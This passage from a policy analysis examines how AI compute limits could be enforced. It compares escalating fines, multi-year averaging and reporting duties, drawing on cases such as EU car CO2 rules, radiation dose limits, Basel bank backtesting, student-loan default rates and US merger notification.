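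A developer could also try to escape its record by setting up a new subsidiary. After the regulator catches the developer in the first year, a subsidiary with a clean record would be worth an expected $750 million over the remaining two years, far more than it costs to set up. EU competition law largely prevents this by treating a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking. An AI law would need a similar rule, and would also have to specify whether the record passes to a buyer of the model or of the team that trained it.

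The law has to define what counts as a repeat violation. Suppose a developer releases a model and three modified versions without the documents the RAISE Act requires. The maximum fine is $1 million if a court treats the four releases as one violation, and $10 million if it treats them as a first violation and three later ones. The European Commission's practice of treating later development as part of the same model would favour the lower count.

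The total fine also depends on when a breach counts as a repeat. If a regulator in the running example discovers two years of full excess at once, the fines total $12,000 million when the second year counts as a repeat, but $6,000 million when only breaches committed after an earlier finding count as repeats, as in EU competition law.

AI regulators may be able to check past conduct more easily than pollution regulators can. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment in which audits of past years produced more compliance than closer scrutiny of future ones, because people caught cheating could not protect themselves by behaving well for a while. They point out that environmental regulators often can't check past emissions. But training runs leave chip logs and cloud bills, which a law could require developers to keep. If each annual inspection also covered earlier years and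 had an independent 50% chance of finding a past breach, a first-year breach would be 87.5% likely to be found by the end of the third year. The expected fine at $15 million per unit would then be $2,625 million, exceeding the $2,000 million gain even without a higher rate for repeated breaches.

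## Averaging a limit over several years

Escalating fines apply to each year separately and rise with the number of violations. A law can also apply a limit to the average over several years, so that a low year makes up for a high one. The EU gave carmakers this option in 2025.

### Four rules that sound alike

With the running example's cap of 100 units a year, a regulator can take three years into account in at least four ways:

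- **Multi-year average:** it adds up the developer's use over a fixed three-year period, divides by three and compares the result with 100.
- **Rolling total:** every year, it adds up the latest three years and compares the total with 300.
- **Count of breaches:** it counts the years above 100 within a window and acts if there are too many, such as two in any three years.
- **Run of bad years:** it acts only after several consecutive years above 100, such as three.

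The same six years of compute use can be legal under one rule and a breach under another.

| Units used in years 1 to 6 | Multi-year average | Rolling total | Two breaches in three years | Three bad years in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 300, 300, 0, 0 | Legal | Breach | Breach | Legal |
| 300, 100, 100, 300, 100, 100 | Breach | Breach | Legal | Legal |
| 300, 300, 0, 300, 300, 0 | Breach | Breach | Breach | Legal |
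| 105 every year | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |

In the first row, the developer uses one period's entire allowance in its last year and the next period's in its first year. It uses 600 units in two years, and both three-year averages are exactly 100. A rolling total prevents this because years 3 and 4 fall in the same window. The rule about three consecutive years over the limit has the oddest results. It allows a developer to use 1,200 units over the six years if it uses none in every third year, but penalises one that uses 630.

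### Fewer wrong verdicts

The main benefit of averaging is that random measurement errors partly cancel out. Suppose a firm uses 90 units a year against a limit of 100. Errors in measuring its use have a standard deviation of 15 units and are independent from year to year. The regulator wrongly finds a breach if the firm's use is overestimated by more than 10 units, or 0.67 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens in about 25% of years.

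Averaging n independent errors divides their standard deviation by √n. Over three years, the standard deviation falls from 15 units to 8.7, so an error of 10 units is 1.15 standard deviations. The chance of a wrong finding drops to about 12%, or 7% over five years.

The table compares this firm with one that really uses 110 units a year.

| Test | Firm at 90 wrongly found in breach | Firm at 110 correctly found in breach |
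|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 75% |
| Three-year average | 12% | 88% |
| At least one year of three above the limit | 58% | 98% |
| At least two years of three above the limit | 16% | 84% |
| All three years above the limit | 2% | 42% |

A regulator that tests every year and fines any failure has a 58% chance of wrongly fining the compliant firm at least once in three years. Requiring three failures in a row almost eliminates this risk, but the firm that is always over the limit usually avoids a fine. The three-year average wrongly fines the compliant firm less often than the two-out-of-three count and catches the firm over the limit more often, because it accounts for how far each reading is from the limit.

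A bias that recurs every year does not average out. If the firm at 90 units overstates its use by 10 units every year, its expected reading is exactly 100, and it has a 50% chance of failing however many years are averaged. Averaging does harm if the firm at 110 units understates its use by 15 every year. One year's figures then show a breach 37% of the time, but a three-year average shows one only 28% of the time, and averaging more years makes the regulator even more likely to miss it. Developers that estimate compute with the same method each year could easily have this problem, so averaging does not remove the need to check the method.

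### Using three years' allowance at once

Averaging also allows a developer to use its whole three-year allowance in one year. In the running example, the developer can use 300 units in the first year and none in the next two, and it still complies because its three-year average is 100.

If compute were worth the same every year, the developer would gain nothing by moving its use to the first year. But if it is racing to release a model first, and a unit is worth $10 million in the first year and only $4 million later, moving 200 units to the first year brings in an extra $1.2 billion without breaching the limit or risking a fine.

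An annual ceiling of 150 units blocks this plan. The developer could still use 150, 150 and 0 units, but it would move only 50 units forward into the first year, for a gain of $300 million. The ceiling has to be well below what the developer can physically use. A ceiling of 300 would have no effect here, because the developer doesn't have enough chips to exceed it.

Whether such bunching matters depends on how harm rises with use. If every unit does the same harm whenever it is used, 300 units do as much harm in one year as in three, and averaging adds no harm. But if each year's harm rises with the square of that year's use, three years at 100 units produce 30,000 points of harm, while 300, 0 and 0 produce 90,000. With the ceiling, the worst pattern is 150, 150 and 0, which produces 45,000. Averaging is most harmful when harm begins only above some level, say 200 units in a year. A developer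 that uses 100 units every year then does no harm, while one that uses 300 in the first year does harm that its two idle years cannot undo.

### An average with a ceiling

Radiation protection combines a multi-year average with a single-year ceiling. Regulators measure doses in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that accounts for the biological effects of different kinds of radiation. The limit for workers is 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, or 100 mSv in total, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, a guide to the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, gives the same numbers for the lens of the eye.

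The two numbers roughly match two kinds of harm. Radiation protection is based on the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to the accumulated dose, so the total matters most. High doses over a short time can also damage tissue directly, a possibility ICRPaedia mentions for emergencies with acute doses of up to about 1,000 mSv. The 50 mSv ceiling leaves a wide safety margin below that level.

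For the public, the guide recommends a limit of 1 mSv a year and allows more in a single year in special circumstances, provided the five-year average does not exceed 1 mSv. It lists no separate single-year ceiling. One is less necessary because receiving the whole five-year allowance at once would mean a dose of only 5 mSv, a tenth of the single-year ceiling for workers.

The choice between fixed and rolling periods matters here too. The international recommendation for the eye averages the dose over "defined periods of 5 years", so a worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two of the next, a total of 200 mSv in four years, and still meet both averages. European law applies the average to any five consecutive years, which limits the total over those four years to 100 mSv.

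### Counting a bank's bad days

Banks use statistical models to estimate how much they could lose on their trading, and the estimate helps determine how much capital they must hold. A bank could hold less capital by choosing a model that understates its risk. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international committee of banking supervisors, published *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*, which set out a way to check models against what happened afterwards.

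Each day, the bank's model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, and assign the model to a green, amber (originally yellow) or red zone. Under the Basel Committee's current rules, the zone determines the multiplier the bank applies to its risk estimate when calculating its capital.

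| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

For a risk estimate of $100 million, the requirement is $150 million with four exceptions, $170 million with five, and $200 million with ten. Supervisors can also add a separate charge for other weaknesses in the model.

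The boundaries come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of exceptions if they occur independently. An accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions a year, with about an 11% chance of five or more and about a one in 4,000 chance of ten or more. A model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone, a 53% chance of amber and a 3% chance of red.

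The amber zone exists because these odds overlap. The Saudi central bank's (SAMA's) version of the rules, *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, explains that either an accurate or an inaccurate model could produce amber results, so before acting, the supervisor encourages the bank to present more information. Over ten separate years, a bank with an accurate model has about a two-in-three chance of at least one amber result. A severe penalty for five exceptions would therefore fall on many banks with accurate models, while a 13% increase in the capital requirement is easier to justify. Exceptions also tend to cluster in a market crisis, so the true chance of a false alarm is probably higher than the binomial figure.

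A count of exceptions ignores their size. A loss just above the model's figure and a loss ten times that figure each count as one exception, so once a day's loss is certain to exceed the figure, the multiplier gives the bank no reason to limit it, which is again the problem of marginal deterrence. A count also needs many observations. A regulator with 250 daily results can distinguish a 1% exception rate from a 3% rate fairly well, but one with three annual results has very little data.

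### Three bad years for a college

The US government bases each college's default rate on the share of its borrowers who default on their federal loans within three years of starting to repay them. According to CU Times (2018), a college risks losing access to federal loans and to Pell Grants, the main federal grants for students from poorer families, if its rate reaches 30% three years in a row or exceeds 40% in any one year.

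Requiring three bad years in a row protects a college that has one unlucky group of students, and the ceiling ensures that a single disastrous year is still penalized. But a college with rates of 39%, 39% and 29%, repeated indefinitely, would never trigger either test, although its average is nearly 36%, while a college with a rate of 31% every year would lose access after the third year.

Colleges found that they could stay under the limit more easily by delaying defaults until after the three-year repayment window. *Federal Student Loans* (2018), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that some had hired consultants who encouraged borrowers with overdue payments to enter *forbearance*, a temporary pause in payments during which interest continues to build up. Borrowers don't default during forbearance, so a long enough pause delays any default until the college is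 no longer accountable for it. GAO studied nine consultants that worked for more than 1,300 schools. It estimated that three years of forbearance would cost a typical borrower with $30,000 in loans an extra $6,700 in interest.

GAO later told Congress that one in five of the borrowers who started repayment in 2013 had spent at least a year and a half in forbearance. Defaults among them were more common in year four, just after the window closed, which suggests that forbearance had delayed some defaults instead of preventing them. Borrowers can ask for forbearance themselves, so the colleges and their consultants did not cause all of it. But they had a strong reason to encourage it, because the penalty was severe and forbearance cost the college almost nothing.

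Congress had known about the weakness for nearly twenty years. GAO's 1999 report *Student Loans* calculated the effect of leaving borrowers with postponed payments out of the default rate. For the 1996 group of borrowers, the number of schools above the threshold, then 25%, would have risen from 352 to 533. A longer window would make it harder to delay defaults past its end, but not impossible. Stopping the clock while a borrower is in forbearance would remove the advantage of delay. In 2018 GAO suggested that Congress consider changing the law.

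### Why carmakers asked for three years

The European Commission gives the EU's average target for new cars as 93.6 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre from 2025 to 2029 and 49.5 grams from 2030. Each carmaker originally had to meet its own version of the target every year or pay €95 per car for each gram over it.

In February 2025 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, estimated the industry's penalties for that year at about €16 billion and blamed "sluggish demand" for electric cars, according to DieselNet's *ACEA calls for CO2 penalty relief for 2025 for cars and vans* (2025). It argued that paying the penalties or complying in other ways would damage the industry's competitiveness and ability to sustain jobs. France had already requested similar relief in *The need to avoid weakening car manufacturers through penalties* (Council of the EU, 2024), which proposed sparing companies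 the fines while keeping the targets.

Aurélien de Meaux, who runs the charging company Electra, told Parodi and Blenkinsop that the industry's estimate was wrong because it used sales from the first half of 2024. He put the likely fines at €4 billion to €6 billion, and thought trading credits could halve them. Sales from 2024 were a doubtful guide because carmakers have an incentive to hold back electric models until they count towards a new target. Average emissions rose in both 2019 and 2024, the last years before stricter targets, according to the EEA, the EU's environment agency. Some of the weak sales behind the request for relief may therefore have been the industry's own choice.

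The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) kept the target but changed the averaging period, so each carmaker must meet its target on average over 2025 to 2027. Years with more registrations count for more, and the Commission calculates any fine after the period ends. Carmakers can combine their fleets into a pool with a joint target, and the amendment gave them until the end of 2027 to form pools covering 2025 and 2026.

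Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that averaging, unlike scrapping or postponing the targets, was fair to "those who did their homework", as The Irish Times' *EU eases emissions rules on petrol cars to help industry* (2025) reported. Jim Rowan, then chief executive of Volvo Cars, disagreed and said the industry could not keep delaying. Companies that had invested early to meet the 2025 deadline lost part of their advantage over those that had not. They may also have lost income, since slower rivals pay to join their pools.

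### The low years that would have happened anyway

In principle, three-year averaging does not increase emissions, because a carmaker that is 5.6 grams over the target in 2025 has to be 5.6 grams under it later. The ICCT's *Public comments on the European Commission proposal* (2025) explained that part of this offset came from reductions carmakers were already going to make. The target stays flat until 2029 and then falls by 47%. Carmakers cannot make such a large cut all at once, so they would have been well under the target in 2027 even without averaging.

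The ICCT, a clean-transport research group, described a case it considered realistic, in which averaging would raise the emissions of new cars by 5.6 grams in 2025 and 2.6 grams in 2026, with no extra reduction in 2027. Each gram adds about 3.2 million tonnes over the lifetime of a year's new cars, so the two increases total about 26 million tonnes, the low end of the group's forecast for a three-year period. *How the 3-year average flexibility weakens the 2025 car CO2 target* (2025), by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), reached similar results.

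| Averaging period | ICCT forecast of extra lifetime CO2 (million tonnes) | T&E forecast (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, 2025–2026 | 8–16 | 20 |
| Three years, 2025–2027 | 26–51 | 50 |
| Five years, 2025–2029 | 127–201 | 185 |

The carmakers wanted the five-year version. It is several times worse because it includes 2028 and 2029, when they would have been furthest below the target anyway.

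Both groups described *banking and borrowing* as a better alternative. A carmaker could still exceed the target and make up for it later, but it would earn credits only for beating a line that falls steadily from the 2025 target to the 2030 one. In 2027 that line would be at about 76 grams instead of 93.6. T&E also wanted a 5% limit on the debt, 5% interest, and fixed repayment dates. It estimated that this system would save 35 million tonnes if carmakers repaid the debt in 2027, or add 5 million if they waited until 2029. The ICCT acknowledged that banking and borrowing would take longer to prepare.

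### What the carmakers did with the extra time

New cars emitted an average of 96.7 grams per kilometre in 2025, down 10 grams from 2024, according to provisional EEA figures. Electric cars made up 18.9% of registrations, up from 14.4%. That share was within the 18% to 21% the ICCT had expected with averaging, and below the 25% it had expected without it. The ICCT had also expected averaging to raise emissions by 5 to 7 grams above a baseline of 94, but they were less than 3 grams above it. This comparison is only a rough check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without averaging.

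Journal Auto's *Émissions de CO2 : la flexibilité sur trois ans sauve les constructeurs européens* (2026) reported that three-year averaging saved six pools from fines for 2025, including Renault, Volkswagen and the pool that Stellantis, Ford and Toyota shared with Tesla. Volkswagen was furthest from its target, at about 8 grams over. Under annual compliance, this would have cost it €760 per car.

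Compliance improved quickly in 2026. By the end of October, pools were on average 1 gram below their targets for the period so far, according to ICCT estimates in Journal Auto's *Normes CO2 : la menace des amendes s'éloigne pour les constructeurs* (2026). Electric cars reached 25% of sales in the first ten months. Stellantis was exactly on target, and only three pools were still over: Volkswagen by 5 grams, Hyundai by 4 and the Chinese group SAIC by 1.

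To make up for its excess emissions so far, Volkswagen has to average about 8 grams below its target for the remaining 14 months, assuming its registrations are steady and its pool stays the same. The French research institute IMT nevertheless expects every pool to comply. In October, T&E also expected the European companies to comply, and took this as proof that the targets work. High oil prices and government subsidies also helped, according to cash.ch's *Studie*, so the industry was partly lucky.

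The record so far partly supports each side. The carmakers used the extra time to catch up, which is what they had said they needed it for. But they had been too pessimistic about demand. An ACEA paper had predicted that electric cars were unlikely to exceed 17% or 18% of the market in 2025.

### Overshooting first and lobbying later

Averaging creates a political risk, because a company can go over the limit early and then ask for relief before it has to make up the excess. A longer period gives it more time to ask. The official check of a carmaker's emissions finishes about 18 months after each year ends, so a fine for the 2025 to 2027 period might not be final until mid-2029, more than four years after the first of the cars went on sale.

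The 2025 regulation called the change a "one-off flexibility". That December, the Commission proposed a new averaging period for cars, from 2030 to 2032, and lowering the 2035 target from 100% to 90%, according to an ICCT press release. In ACEA's *Amendment*, the carmakers asked for the new period to start in 2028. This would have added two years in which they expected their emissions to be far below the target, giving them more credit for reductions they were going to make anyway.

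By December 2026 the EU had not settled the matter, but all the main proposals were looser than the existing law. The European Parliament's environment committee voted on 4 November for averaging over 2029 to 2031 and for a 2035 target of 87.5%, according to Leroy (2026), *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035*. A draft from the Irish presidency of the Council would instead let carmakers save up to 7 grams of credit in 2029 for use in the next two years, as Il Messaggero's *Auto Ue* reported. If sales were equal each year, that would in effect raise the target for 2030 and 2031 from 49.5 grams to 53. Ireland offered further concessions on 5 December and hoped member states would agree on 9 December, according to Business Standard's *EU countries move closer to deal on new emissions rules for cars*.

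Vans come closer to the pattern of overshooting and then seeking relief. New vans emitted an average of 172.1 grams in 2025, against a target of 153.9. The committee voted to extend the averaging period for vans to 2029, which ACEA had also requested. If this becomes law, van makers will have two more years to make up for their existing excess. The committee would also cut the 2030 reduction target for vans from 50% to 35%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*. Emissions in the later years, which were supposed to be low enough to balance the early high ones, might therefore not be very low.

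The case is weaker for cars. The companies won relief before the first year of the new target was over, and most then came close to meeting the target. The later requests concern future targets and come from companies that expect to comply with the present one, though they do suggest that one concession makes the next easier to ask for. Relief can also be justified when circumstances change, and a legislator may not be able to tell a real shortage of customers from a strategic delay.

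In the running example, a fine of $25 million per excess unit no longer deters if there is a 40% chance of relief before the averaging period ends, just as with a 40% chance of repeal.

A large overshoot also gives the developer a stronger reason to lobby for a waiver. A developer that uses 300 units in the first year must leave its chips idle for the next two. If compute is still worth $10 million a unit, a waiver restoring its normal allowance of 100 units in each of those years is worth $2 billion. With an annual ceiling of 150 units, the developer can be at most 100 units ahead of its allowance after two years, so a waiver for the third year is worth at most $1 billion.

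The regulator could also collect a provisional fine every year and refund it if the developer meets the average. A developer that missed the average would then have to campaign for a refund rather than against a fine. But at $25 million per unit, it would have to pay $5 billion after a first year at 300 units, or $1.25 billion after a year at the ceiling of 150. Averaging on those terms would give little relief to a company short of cash, and the carmakers had asked for averaging largely to avoid paying fines while they were investing in electric cars.

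## Which compute quantities can be averaged

Averaging suits car emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage in 2025 as in 2027, so a cleaner year can make up for a dirtier one. Whether averaging works for compute depends on which quantity a rule limits.

### A single training run

A model's training compute can only rise, so a model that passes 10^25 FLOP stays above that threshold permanently, even if training runs in later years are smaller.

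An average over all the models a developer trains would also be easy to manipulate. If a cap of 10^25 FLOP applied to a developer's average training run over three years, the developer could train one model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and nine small ones with 10^24 each. The average would be 9.9 × 10^24, which is under the cap, even though the largest model used nine times the permitted compute. The small models would add only 10% to the compute used for the large one.

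A regulator could more usefully average two estimates of the same run, one based on the model and its training data, the other on the chips. If their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 15%, the error of the average has a standard deviation of about 11%.

### A developer's yearly training total

A yearly total resets to zero each January, which makes it more like a carmaker's emissions. Averaging it is a reasonable way to limit training's electricity use or the overall pace of development, but it works badly for preventing a single very capable model, because the developer in the running example could put its whole three-year allowance of 300 units into one run.

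Even a plain annual cap limits the size of a model only loosely. The developer can use 25 units a month, so a run from September to April could use 200 units, with 100 in each calendar year. Under fixed three-year averages, a two-year run across the boundary between periods could use 600. A rolling 12-month total would stop the eight-month run, but not a 200-unit run spread over two years.

### Installed chips and the AI Diffusion Rule

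Chip capacity is the amount of hardware a company has at a given moment, and it determines how large a run the company can finish in a given time. If a capacity limit applied to a three-year average, the company could build a cluster three times the permitted size, use it for a year and then sell the chips.

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is probably the closest any government has come to a multi-year compute quota. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, wrote it to limit how many advanced AI chips most countries could obtain. The rule largely exempted 18 low-risk destinations and kept the stricter controls already in place on China and other arms-embargoed countries. It measured chips in *total processing performance* (TPP), roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100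 has a TPP of about 15,800.

| Limit | Million TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one customer, per calendar year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| One country, for all of 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| The same company, early 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

None of these limits was an average. The country limit capped the three-year total, so a country could install all 50,000 chips at once but then add no more before 2028. Approved companies, which had to meet security conditions, had separate allowances that did not count towards the country's. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives predictability for industry as one reason for publishing a three-year schedule.

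BIS set the company ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Averaging would have defeated the purpose of this lag. A company held only to the 12-quarter average of about 3,086 million TPP could have installed that full amount at the start of 2025, when the quarterly ceiling was just over a fifth as high. The one-year lag implies that a leading cluster in early 2025 had about 1,899 million TPP, the ceiling for a year later, so the company's cluster could have been about 60% larger than the leading one.

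Chips that a company lost, damaged or resold stopped counting towards the limits. That makes sense for a limit on installed chips, but it could also have helped smugglers, because a company that recorded diverted chips as lost would have had room to import replacements.

It is not known how companies would have used these allowances. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that officials would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

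The new rule requires a licence to export chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this figure is the combined capacity of the chips at one data centre or a group of linked ones. It equals about 760 H100s and involves no averaging.

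### Compute used to run models

Developers also use compute for *inference*, which is running a model to answer a question or carry out a task. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that their compute thresholds don't count inference, so there is no inference limit yet to which an averaging period could apply.

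If a government limited compute use to restrain electricity use, averaging would suit the limit well. Demand varies from day to day, and a limit on the busiest day would leave chips idle for much of the year. The risk from averaging depends on the developer's spare capacity. A developer whose limit is 80% of what its chips can do can never exceed that limit by more than 25%, whereas a developer with three times the permitted capacity could run at three times the limit for a while.

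Ansari is more concerned that inference can substitute for training. A capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. A yearly average could easily miss this, because using ten times the normal daily compute on one dangerous task for a day would raise a developer's average by only 2.5%. A limit on each task or customer would address this concern better, though a user could try to split the work between accounts.

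### Late reports

Averaging reporting delays would excuse the delays that matter most. Suppose a developer has 72 hours to report each safety incident. It reports nine minor incidents within an hour each and a serious one after 29 days. Its average delay is at most 70.5 hours, so it passes, but the nine prompt reports don't help the people whom an earlier warning of the serious incident would have protected. The developer could also lower its average by reporting more trivial incidents promptly.

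A regulator could instead require a certain share of reports to arrive on time, much as bank supervisors count exceptions. This works for large numbers of routine filings, but a frontier developer may file only a few each year. With ten reports a year, a 95% standard would allow no late reports.

### Windows that decide who is covered

Some digital and AI laws look back over months or years to decide which companies have to obey them. The FRONTIER Act's duties for large frontier developers apply to a developer that, with its affiliates, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For the very large tier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, these totals are recalculated on the first day of each month.

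A three-year total is slow to pick up a fast-growing company. Suppose a developer with enough revenue spends $100 million in its first year, $250 million in its second and $625 million in its third, evenly within each year. The total is $975 million, so it is still below the large tier. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it qualifies one month into the fourth year, when it is spending more than $1.5 billion a year. A test of the latest 12 months against a third of the three-year threshold, $333 million, would have covered it ten months earlier. After qualifying, it would have another 90 days to publish its safety framework. An advantage of the long window is that a company can't escape the duties by cutting its spending for a few months.

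The bill's compute test has no such window. A *frontier developer* is any company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the threshold. One run above the threshold therefore seems to keep a company in the lowest tier indefinitely, unless the regulator raises it.

The EU's Digital Markets Act also looks at three financial years, but applies its turnover and user thresholds to each year separately. It presumes that a company is large enough if its EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years. A company with turnovers of €20 billion, €20 billion and €7 billion would fail this test, although its average is more than twice the threshold. It could still qualify through a separate test of its market value. The company's service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the three years.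 A fast-growing service can therefore be far above both user thresholds for two years before the presumption applies.

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, averaged over six months. Once the European Commission has designated a service, it removes the designation only if the average stays below 45 million for an uninterrupted year. This prevents a service near the threshold from losing and regaining its designation with every seasonal dip.

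A breach still counts under all of these windows. A developer that misses a deadline while the FRONTIER Act covers it has still broken the law if its spending later falls below the threshold. Raising the threshold would not undo the breach either, because the change would apply only to obligations that arise after it takes effect. The summary of the bill from Rep. Trahan's office does not mention averaging violations. As of early December 2026, no AI law or bill appears to average breaches over several years.

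### When use grows every year

Averaging over past years also understates the current level of a quantity that is growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This figure covers the whole market, and a single developer's use could grow faster or slower.

Suppose a developer's use does grow at that rate, from 1 unit to 2.5 and then 6.25. Its three-year average is 3.25 units, so its use in the third year is 1.9 times the average. If use multiplies by g each year, the ratio is

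3g² / (1 + g + g²)

According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, the ratio is 2.1.

In the running example, a developer whose compute use grows 2.5-fold each year could use 31, 77 and 192 units over three years and still meet an average of 100. It would exceed the cap by 92% in the third year without deliberate bunching. Under a rolling three-year limit, it would then have to cut its use to 31 units in the fourth year, a fall of 84%. A waiver that let it stay at 192 would be worth about $1.6 billion, so a developer growing normally would have a strong reason to lobby for relief.

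Growth also makes averaging less effective against random measurement errors. If each year's error is 15%, a three-year average reduces it to about 9% when use is steady but only to about 10% when use grows 2.5-fold a year, because the third year makes up nearly two-thirds of the total. This gain in accuracy is small given how far the rule lets the latest year's use exceed the cap.

A shorter window or an annual ceiling would limit the overshoot. The table shows how much compute a developer could use in the last year of the averaging period, and how much it could use in one year if it saved its whole allowance and had enough chips.

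| Rule | Last year, with 2.5-fold growth (units) | One year, with everything saved for it (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual limit of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two-year average of 100 | 143 | 200 |
| Three-year average of 100 | 192 | 300 |
| Three-year average of 100, with a ceiling of 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Five-year average of 100 | 303 | 500 |

The ceiling is more effective than cutting the window from three years to two, at least if the developer wants to concentrate its use. It also leaves some room for an unusually busy year. But 150 units is 50% above the cap, so a regulator that considers 100 the most it can safely allow in a year should not average at all.

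Another option is a limit that grows with the industry. The AI Diffusion Rule's company ceilings tripled in the first year and rose 2.7-fold in the second. Regulators can also set a limit as a share of another growing quantity. A January 2026 export rule in the Federal Register required, as a licence condition, that a chip's total shipments to China and Macau not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States. A share needs no growth forecast, but it sets no fixed ceiling on the total, so it would not work as a cap on dangerous training.

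A limit on each training run is the only one of these remedies that directly restricts the size of a model. A yearly limit restricts only the speed of training, so a developer could spread a 300-unit run over three years at 100 units a year. With a per-run limit, the regulator would have to count later training towards the same model, as the EU does, or a developer could divide one large run into several smaller ones.

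A per-run limit does not restrict the number of runs. A developer whose compute grows 2.5 times a year could train 2.5 times as many models at the limit each year, or use the extra compute for inference. A government that wanted to slow AI development as a whole would also need a yearly limit on total compute. It could average that total over two or three years, with a ceiling on any single year, as long as the per-run limit allowed no averaging.

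## Enforcing the duty to report

The AI laws now in force penalise developers for failing to report, so they rely on companies to hand over information that may cost them money. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a company would do this. Suppose a company that reports a harmful act pays r. A company that stays silent pays a penalty s if the regulator finds out, which happens with probability p. A company that cares only about the average cost reports when

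r ≤ p × s

The right side is Becker's expected penalty, and Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting r equal to it. Breaking the rule then costs a company the same on average as before, so deterrence is unchanged. But the regulator no longer has to examine the companies that report themselves. Suppose 20 of 100 companies break a rule and the regulator examines half of all companies. If the 20 report themselves, the regulator only has to examine half of the remaining 80, which takes 40 examinations instead of 50.

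Under a reporting threshold, r is mainly the cost of the duties that come with reporting. Suppose these duties would cost the developer in the running example $60 million, including income lost to a later release. If the developer stays silent and the regulator finds out, it has to pay the penalty and carry out the duties as well. Writing D for the cost of the duties, the developer reports when

D ≤ p × (s + D)

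The penalty therefore has to be at least D × (1 − p) / p.

| Chance that the regulator finds out | Smallest penalty that makes reporting worthwhile ($M) | Time to reach it at $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 week |
| 50% | 60 | 2 months |
| 25% | 180 | 6 months |
| 10% | 540 | 18 months |
| 5% | 1,140 | 3 years |

A daily fine makes it expensive for a developer to stay silent for long only if the regulator is likely to find out. If the chance of discovery is 50%, staying silent becomes more expensive than reporting after two months, but at 5% this takes three years. A flat fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, would make silence more expensive than reporting only if the chance of discovery were more than 98%.

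Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons people stay silent in practice. The reward for reporting may be too small, some people underestimate the penalty or don't realise they have broken a rule, and others know they are unusually unlikely to be caught. The last reason probably matters most for a frontier developer, which knows what records it keeps and who has seen them.

### Merger notification in the United States

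American merger law has used a reporting threshold for fifty years. Before that, companies could merge without telling the government, leaving it to undo the deal afterward. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) describes the case against El Paso Natural Gas, which had bought its only potential rival. The case lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 required companies to notify the federal antitrust agencies of mergers above a certain size and wait before completing them. The threshold determines which mergers must be reported, not which are legal, so the agencies can also challenge smaller ones, though they may not learn of them.

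Companies that completed a merger without the required notification faced a penalty of up to $53,088 a day in 2025. At that maximum rate, a year of violation would cost about $19 million, or 14% of the value of a merger at the recent notification threshold of $134 million.

In 2001 the main threshold jumped from $10–15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used the change to study the effects of notification. It compared newly exempt mergers with mergers large enough to require notification both before and after the change. Within each group, it also compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm competition, with other mergers.

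Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* reports that notifications fell by 70% and investigations by 90%. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply compared with other mergers among newly exempt deals, but not among larger deals. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers between competitors a year. The companies bought in these extra deals over ten years had combined annual revenue of about $50 billion.

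By 2011, mergers with an undisclosed price had also risen by nearly 50% relative to those with a published price. Wollmann attributes this partly to companies withholding prices strategically, since publishing the terms of an exempt merger could alert the agencies to it.

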